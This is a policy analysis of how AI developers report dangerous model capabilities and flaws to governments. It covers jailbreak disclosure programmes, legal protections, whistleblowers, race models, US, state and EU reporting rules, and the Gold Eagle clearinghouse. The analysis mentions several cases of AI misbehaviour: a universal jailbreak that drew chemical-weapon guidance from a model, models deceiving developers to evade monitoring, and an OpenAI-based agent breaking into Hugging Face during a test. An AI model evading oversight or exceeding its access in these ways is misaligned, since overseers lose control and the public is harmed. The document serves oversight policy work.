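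Any vulnerability programmes run by Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks. Google has said that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, and it relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", gave no acknowledgement and no room to explain how the jailbreak worked. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

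This account comes from two people who work in the field and want better treatment for it, and one unanswered email doesn't show how SpaceXAI handles reports in general. But the programmes' terms are public, and a newer programme at Anthropic shows that a company can offer better ones. After the government restricted Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to outside pressure, which is plausible, since Anthropic kept its strict NDA for jailbreaks involving weapons that could kill far more people.

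When the official reporting channel is unattractive, researchers take their findings elsewhere. Many jailbreakers publish on the social network X, where criminals can read the method before anyone has fixed the flaw. Others may stop looking. Anthropic has written that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be tempted to sell their findings on a black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow researchers to notify governments and other affected developers, and to publish a general account after a fix or a set period. They want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose a third-party clearinghouse that would alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Part of this system already exists. In July 2026 the academics behind FLARE-AI released a tool that sends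 reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process, though developers can still decline to take part.

Permission to notify governments is the most valuable of these changes for capability reports. Publication after a fix matters less, because a dangerous capability often has no fix.

### Legal protection for those who report

O'Brien and colleagues propose remedies for different fears about reporting. A standard online form, modelled on the one CISA uses for cyber threats, would show a company in advance exactly what it has to disclose and make reports less likely to leave out something the recipient needs.

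Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, including those it received from companies. The act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release could harm a company's competitive position. O'Brien and colleagues want the clearinghouse to apply this exemption to capability reports. This would stop competitors from obtaining reports through records requests, but it would not prevent theft or careless disclosure by officials.

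A contract can cover some of what the law doesn't. The Department of Homeland Security often uses Information Sharing and Access Agreements, under which an organisation regularly supplies information and the government promises to handle it in specified ways. Under a similar agreement, an AI developer would promise to send complete and accurate reports, and agencies would promise to keep them confidential, use them only for the agreed purposes as far as the law allows, and keep them from the developer's competitors. The agreement would also specify what happens after a breach, starting with immediate notice to the clearinghouse. This needs no new legislation and could start with the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, but it would be less useful to a researcher who has a single finding to report and no lawyer.

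The broadest protection would follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known as CISA 2015 and easily confused with the agency. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), sets out what it does for companies that share cyber threat information:

- Companies can exchange the information with each other without antitrust liability.
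- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- Freedom-of-information laws, both federal and local, do not apply to what they share.
- Sharing a document does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

The limit on government use may be the most important of these for an AI developer, because it addresses the fear that the government will use a company's own report against it. But the act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A software flaw discovered by a model might qualify, but a finding that the model can help make a nerve agent almost certainly would not. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want Congress to pass a new law modeled on the act.

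The original cyber information sharing law has become unreliable. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025, restored it that November, let it lapse again early in 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July, and the Senate had not taken it up by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns at the same time, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

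The uncertainty already affects AI. Industry associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the act's protections, and that the administration had made this clear. The associations have an interest in keeping legal protection for their members. Even so, it would be hard to persuade a company's lawyers to approve a permanent flow of sensitive reports under a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

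### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Training a model with a dangerous capability may be legal, so these laws may not protect an employee who reports it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but there is no equivalent federal law.

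The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would prohibit retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology or let a foreign entity acquire it. An "AI violation" includes breaking federal law and failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety.

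That last provision would cover an employee whose company ignores an alarming test result, even if ignoring it is legal. Coverage would be less certain for an employee whose company is handling the result sensibly but has decided not to tell the government. An early warning system needs reports from both.

The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, also includes whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, but it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that any bill that does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

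Employees also need someone competent to tell. CISA and the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies run hotlines, but these do not routinely have AI experts on hand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a separate unit whose staff would know which reports to escalate.

### What a report should contain

A more detailed report may be more useful to the government, but the company also loses more if the report leaks. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal drew partly on *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose ten authors include two Google DeepMind employees. The two proposals are similar on test results and safeguards but differ sharply on how a developer built its model.

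| Information | O'Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Include every test, its scope and who took part | Share with government, other developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Include current and planned measures, with response plans | Share with the same three groups |
| Computing power used in training | Include the amount, the chips, the location and the provider | Government only |
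| Model architecture, training data and training techniques | Leave out | Government only |
| Current and expected uses of the model | Not listed | Government only |
| Incidents and near misses | Not listed | Share with all three groups |

O'Brien and colleagues also ask for the developer's name and address, a standard identifier for the model and a label showing how sensitive the information is. They want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and a way to check them.

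They leave out architecture, data and techniques because, they argue, these are commercially sensitive and would help a thief build a competing system. They would even have the government say explicitly that it doesn't want to know how a developer achieved a capability. Kolt and colleagues reply, in effect, that officials can't judge a technology they don't understand. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft designs thoroughly. They also admit that their categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer may reveal how the developer made it capable.

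The difference arises partly because Kolt and colleagues want to inform regulation in general, for which an official may well need to know how developers train models. A warning has a narrower purpose. A hospital preparing for AI-designed pathogens, for example, doesn't need to know a model's architecture. Each additional piece of confidential information requested also gives the company another reason not to report.

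Defenders need to know how easily others could reproduce a capability, which is harder to judge when a report leaves out the techniques. The report could instead estimate the money, skill and time required, but neither list includes such an estimate.

Kolt and colleagues add an incentive for developers, which they call reciprocity. Only companies that contribute reports would receive information from other companies, and none would see its competitors' training details. A company would benefit from this exchange only if it trusts what its competitors send.

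### Why a competitor may ignore a convincing warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about that trust. It models two competing AI laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and can't see the other's evidence about the risk. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

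The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's behaviour depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In the model, each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it acts only when the risk is very high. Even a compelling warning can therefore fail to produce joint action.

A simple example, with invented numbers and much less detail than the paper's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory would lose 100 in a disaster with its own AI system, and a safety project costing 1 would prevent it. If the rival keeps racing, the laboratory also loses 9 by falling behind during the project, so the project is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the rival has already begun its own safety project, the laboratory gives up only a small lead, worth 2, and will start its project at any risk above 3%.

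Now suppose both laboratories learn that the risk is 6%. If both are racing, each will keep racing, because 6% is too low to justify acting alone. If both had already started their projects, 6% would be enough for them to continue. Both would prefer the second situation, in which each gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 6, but neither will start its project first.

The second result is that selective disclosure leads rivals to discount evidence of danger. A laboratory that wants its rival to take a danger seriously may show only its most frightening evidence. The rival knows this, and also knows that the laboratory would gain if the rival slowed down.

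The discount is reasonable. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A rival that sees one alarming result, and doesn't know how many other results the laboratory left out, learns very little. If it sees all 20, it can tell whether the alarm stands alone. This is a good argument for the full account of tests that O'Brien and colleagues want in every report.

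According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. But a laboratory far ahead of the others will probably be the first to find a new danger, and its rivals will be in the worst position to check its evidence.

Other models of AI races lead to different conclusions about openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing laboratories that get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule, because none could get ahead. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a model of two firms in which greater transparency can do harm when trust is moderate. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it is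 tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

These results are compatible because the laboratories reveal different things in each model. Gan's laboratories give away their lead, the firms in the newsletter's example reveal whether they have stopped, and those in the ICML model reveal evidence of danger. Gan's remedy is hard to combine with an early warning system because attackers could also read the published findings.

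The ICML model assumes two laboratories, private evidence and a safety project that sets a laboratory back in the race. It doesn't measure how real companies behave, so it can't show how often they would ignore a warning. It also doesn't include a government, so applying it to government reporting requires inference. An agency doesn't lose a race by acting on a warning, and it could ask both laboratories to start their safety projects together, which would remove the fear of moving first.

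Credibility would still be a problem. A developer might exaggerate a danger to get officials to restrict its competitors, and officials who suspect this may discount a true report. They could judge reports much better if they could run the tests themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund government testing so that officials would not depend entirely on what companies told them. The ICML model suggests a further benefit, since a laboratory that distrusts its rival's warning might believe the same result from a government tester that is not competing.

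## What governments require or ask developers to report

The US federal government has tried both requiring and asking developers to report evidence of dangerous capabilities. It began with a requirement in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that also defined dual-use models.

### The duty in Biden's order

Section 4.2, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing dual-use models or had shown they intended to. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on whether a model could help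 non-state groups get biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

This is close to the list of findings that a clearinghouse would receive under the 2024 proposals. But the interim duty covered only tests that the company "has conducted", so it required little reporting from companies that ran few tests.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The rules were meant to provide information about developers abroad, who have no duty to report to the US government themselves but may rent computers from US companies.

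A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence, to require reports from developers. Section 705 of the act lets the government demand information from industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long used it to survey companies that supply the armed forces. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models.

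### The rule that BIS proposed

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the survey with a permanent reporting requirement. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. They would have to notify BIS if they carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. BIS left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

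Owners of large computing clusters would also have had to report. The rule set the reporting threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second between the machines. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a little under 12 days. BIS would therefore have known who had the hardware to train a reportable model, even if the owners had not announced plans to train one.

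Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS a list of its relevant activities for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about training, security, red-team results and anything else that bore on safety or national security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to supply what was missing. If BIS found it unclear, the company would have seven days to clarify it. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

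BIS expected the rule to apply to zero to 15 companies, all large. It estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. For companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, this was a trivial burden. The law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* noted that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

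The rule would have worked better for collecting regular information than for giving early warning, because it did not require developers to report a dangerous result when they found one. Suppose a developer sent its notice on 15 April and discovered the next day that its model could attack power stations. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. If BIS sent questions that same day, the developer could wait until 14 August to answer them, 120 days after the discovery. BIS could have sent questions sooner, but only if it had some reason to.

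### The legal doubt and the end of the rule

BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, on how to store such sensitive information, and on the thresholds. A more basic objection was that BIS was using a survey power to impose a duty with no end date. BIS put the rule among its regulations on "Industrial Base Surveys", and had to justify it on that basis. Most of its explanation concerns whether defence contractors could obtain AI models, and whether the models would be reliable and secure enough for military equipment. The explanation ends with the possibility that adversaries would use the models to develop weapons.

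Section 705 covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, and it specifically includes studies of what American industry can do for national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security. BIS could argue that no single survey can describe an industry that changes every few months. A developer could reply that a study eventually ends, and that a recurring duty backed by criminal penalties is regulation, which Congress had not voted for. The developer has the stronger argument on form, but the government might still have won because the wording is broad.

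Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but BIS had not issued one when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no court had to decide the legal question. The order had supplied the proposed rule's definitions, thresholds and most of its questions, so the proposal had little left to implement. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, and a later president could try to use it the same way, but would face the same legal doubt.

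### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures then created their own duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

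Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the law's definition requires actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights or a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophic risk that has come true. But the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

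SB 53 also requires something closer to a capability report. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so these summaries can reach the state before a capability is known outside the company.

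The assessment covers what might go wrong when the company uses the model, such as the model evading oversight, but not what a criminal could do with a copy. This leaves a large gap, since a developer whose unreleased model was very good at designing pathogens could truthfully report that internal use was safe because only a few trusted employees had access. The state also gets only a summary, without the underlying test results. The Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles fires, floods and earthquakes, may forward what it receives to the federal government but does not have to.

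Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Defenders get this information at the same time as everyone else.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the California and New York measures, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then override the states, which it called "reverse federalism". That would give developers one set of forms, but it would also make SB 53's weaknesses national unless Congress fixed them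 first.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report more before release than any of the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

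The EU AI Act leaves the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. On paper, this is the most complete capability report that developers must now routinely give any government.

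The report that developers send to the AI Office still falls short of an early warning. The office collects it to check that the developer is meeting its obligations, and has no duty to alert a hospital or an electricity company about its contents. The report is also due only when the company is about to sell the model in Europe, so the company need not file one for a model it keeps in-house.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning complete products, while the most advanced developers' duty to report incidents concerns models, which the act treats as components of systems. If someone stole a model's weights and had not yet used them, it would be hard to say which AI system had malfunctioned. The code is meant to fill this gap with deadlines of two days for a serious disruption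 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those deadlines bind only signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to decide for itself what the act means by "undue delay".

The table sets the main Californian and European duties beside the two federal schemes.

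| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | Large developer assesses catastrophic risk from using its own model | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Exempt from state public records law | $1 million per violation | Capability evidence before harm, in summary |
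| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from state public records law | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Incidents, plus some deception by models |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Officials must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Notice that a model exists |
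| EU code, model report | Signatory plans to market a model | EU AI Office | Before release, with limited exceptions | As above | As above, for breach of the act itself | Capability evidence before harm |
| EU AI Act and code, incidents | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days for signatories | As above | As above | Incidents only |
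| BIS proposal of 2024 (never in force) | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | BIS | Quarterly, then 30 days to answer questions | No disclosure unless the President finds secrecy harms national defence | Civil and criminal penalties | Capability evidence before harm |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Model passes a classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Left to an unpublished framework | None | Capability evidence before harm, through access |

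New York's 72-hour rule requires developers to report incidents, as does a similar rule in California. A smaller developer in California must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

### Access instead of reports: the June 2026 order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asks developers for access to their models so that officials can run their own tests. Access helps only if officials know which model to ask for and what to look for, and developers usually know more about both.

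The executive order's text in the Federal Register requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a "covered frontier model". The government gets access for up to 30 days before a limited release to trusted partners, such as banks and utilities, which would normally get the model before the public does. Developers may work with officials to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that a still earlier one would have made the scheme mandatory.

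The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore can't cite this section as authority to block a release. It can still use powers from other laws, as the Commerce Department did the same month when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

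For that reason, several observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Lewis Brisbois warned that companies might feel obliged to take part because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that letting officials help choose trusted partners could allow the government to punish companies it was in conflict with. Tom's Hardware noted that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision Anthropic was challenging in court.

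Outsiders can't check these fears against the framework, which was still secret on 13 October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to release it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had previewed it mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Leaving them out is odd for a warning system, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

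The results, like the rules, are hard to see. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the findings, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Some secrecy makes sense for tests of cyberweapons, but a list of participating companies would reveal very little to an attacker.

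In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the danger. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract hackers. The order provided no new funding.

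### Other voluntary arrangements

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has its own agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Unlike the June order, these agreements aren't limited to cyber capabilities, so they cover some of what the order leaves out.

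CAISI has few people and little money for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The AP also reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on some AI systems. The administration has replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" in the centre's name. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

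The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, mostly concerns what companies do internally. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of commitments to monitor models, create a team to check that the monitoring works, and submit to outside audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim to have an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced did not include a deadline for telling the government about a dangerous capability.

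### What Congress is considering

Congress had not passed a federal reporting duty by late November 2026, but members had introduced several bills that would create one. The bills differ in what developers would have to report to the government, and when.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered that breach. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill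 Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make something like the June order compulsory and extend it beyond cyber threats to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before initial release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.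 This default protects companies from agency delays, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the agency was short of staff.

Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The duty on evaluators is the most useful idea in any of these bills for an early warning system. If the law required every tester to report, developers could not keep a finding secret by hiring a tester who would stay silent. But the duty covers only imminent risks, so it would probably not apply to a capability that hostile groups might acquire in a year.

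The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could remove existing duties. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary on 19 November of a version that would instead keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast found that no revised text had followed.

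Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers in the Congress that meets in January, but predicts that divided government will make the rules' scope and timing uncertain. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

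### Should reporting be mandatory?

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that the most useful evidence is hard to compel. A law can make a company submit a form by a deadline, but it is much harder for it to make the company's engineers spend a week with government testers, explaining which results surprised them and what they would try next. Companies that expect a regulator to use their answers against them will have lawyers write them. Voluntary schemes can also start and change quickly. CAISI was testing models under signed agreements while Congress was still debating draft legislation. Officials can adjust a classified benchmark in an afternoon, whereas California's legislators would have to amend a statute to change what counts as an incident.

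The main objection to relying on voluntary schemes is that AI companies can leave them at any time. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, makes this point and argues for mandatory testing. A company is most likely to leave when it has found something that could delay a valuable product, which is when the government most needs to hear from it.

A duty to report also makes a developer's silence more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of making a serious finding in a given year. If 60% of developers with such a finding would volunteer it, a developer that has reported nothing still has about a 9% chance of having one. If a law raised reporting to 95%, that chance would fall to about 1%, and a clearinghouse could reasonably spend its time elsewhere. A duty also removes the disadvantage an honest company suffers when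 it reports a danger and its rivals keep quiet.

Reporting rules only work if companies test for dangerous capabilities. A rule that requires companies to report test results but not to run tests gives them a reason not to test. The interim rules in Biden's executive order on AI had this flaw. Penalties for failing to report push companies to file doubtful findings to protect themselves.

An informal system backed by unstated threats may be worse than either a legal duty to report or a purely voluntary system. A company that fears retaliation has the same reasons to be guarded as one under a legal duty, but it has no published threshold, guaranteed confidentiality or right of appeal. The government still can't be sure that every company will report. The June 2026 framework may be fairer than this, and publishing its unclassified parts would be an easy way to show it.

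The case for a legal duty is strongest for a short notice and weakest for detailed testing. Congress could require large developers and their contracted testers to notify one federal office within days when a model crosses a published capability threshold, including one set by the company itself, whether or not the company plans to release the model. It could also require a minimum set of tests, so that companies could not avoid reporting by not testing. The government could then arrange deeper testing by agreement, as CAISI does now. Developers already run most of the required tests, so the notice would add little burden.

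## What the clearinghouse does and which agency should run it

A duty to notify one federal office achieves little unless its staff know how to handle the notice. The United States has no such office for AI capabilities, but it has a new clearinghouse for software flaws and several agencies that could take on the wider job. In 2024 Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for this role, but that choice is harder to defend now.

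### The work of the office

The clearinghouse collects reports, triages them, forwards the serious ones and maintains relationships with the people who send and receive them. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over the control systems of water plants. The clearinghouse's staff first check that the report contains what its recipient will need, and ask the developer for anything missing. They look for earlier reports of the same ability in other companies' models. Then they judge how urgent the report is and forward it, in this case to CISA.

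Relationships with developers matter because a report about an unreleased model arrives with little context. A CISA engineer who already knows the developer's testers can ask them directly how reliable the result is. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the two sides had no shared facts or settled procedure. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman compares the situation to a pickup game whose players make up the rules as they go. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

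A regulator, not the clearinghouse, would decide whether the developer may release the model. The clearinghouse also wouldn't rerun the developer's tests, as an evaluator such as CAISI could, or send engineers to a water plant under attack. Kraprayoon and colleagues assign verification and response planning to working groups, each led by one agency and made up of agencies, companies and civil society organisations. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

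The clearinghouse could end up doing some of a regulator's work. The 2024 budget pays for "triaging and compliance work", so its staff would presumably pursue companies that failed to file. A company that has just been warned about a late report may be less candid in its next one. Congress could reduce this problem by leaving penalties to another part of the host department and limiting the clearinghouse's compliance work to recording who has filed.

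### What the Treasury's clearinghouse does

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House announced as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department are implementing it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order also required the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director and the NSA. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations.

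Companies take part voluntarily. The White House would not name them and described them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). SC Media expected Anthropic to participate.

Gold Eagle exists because AI models now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports, checks them, removes duplicates and ranks the rest, but it can't order a company to fix a flaw. Selected reports go to VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC has used to coordinate disclosures since 2020, and finders and vendors then follow the usual procedure. K&L Gates describes a separate intake platform that feeds VINCE, whereas Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability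 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that VINCE will itself be the intake system.

The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to intervene because private companies were doing the job well. He thought the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had assigned this role, instead of starting again under the Treasury.

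Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, was more hopeful. She saw value in an office that checks findings before they reach maintainers, removes duplicates and gets fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. She wanted the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

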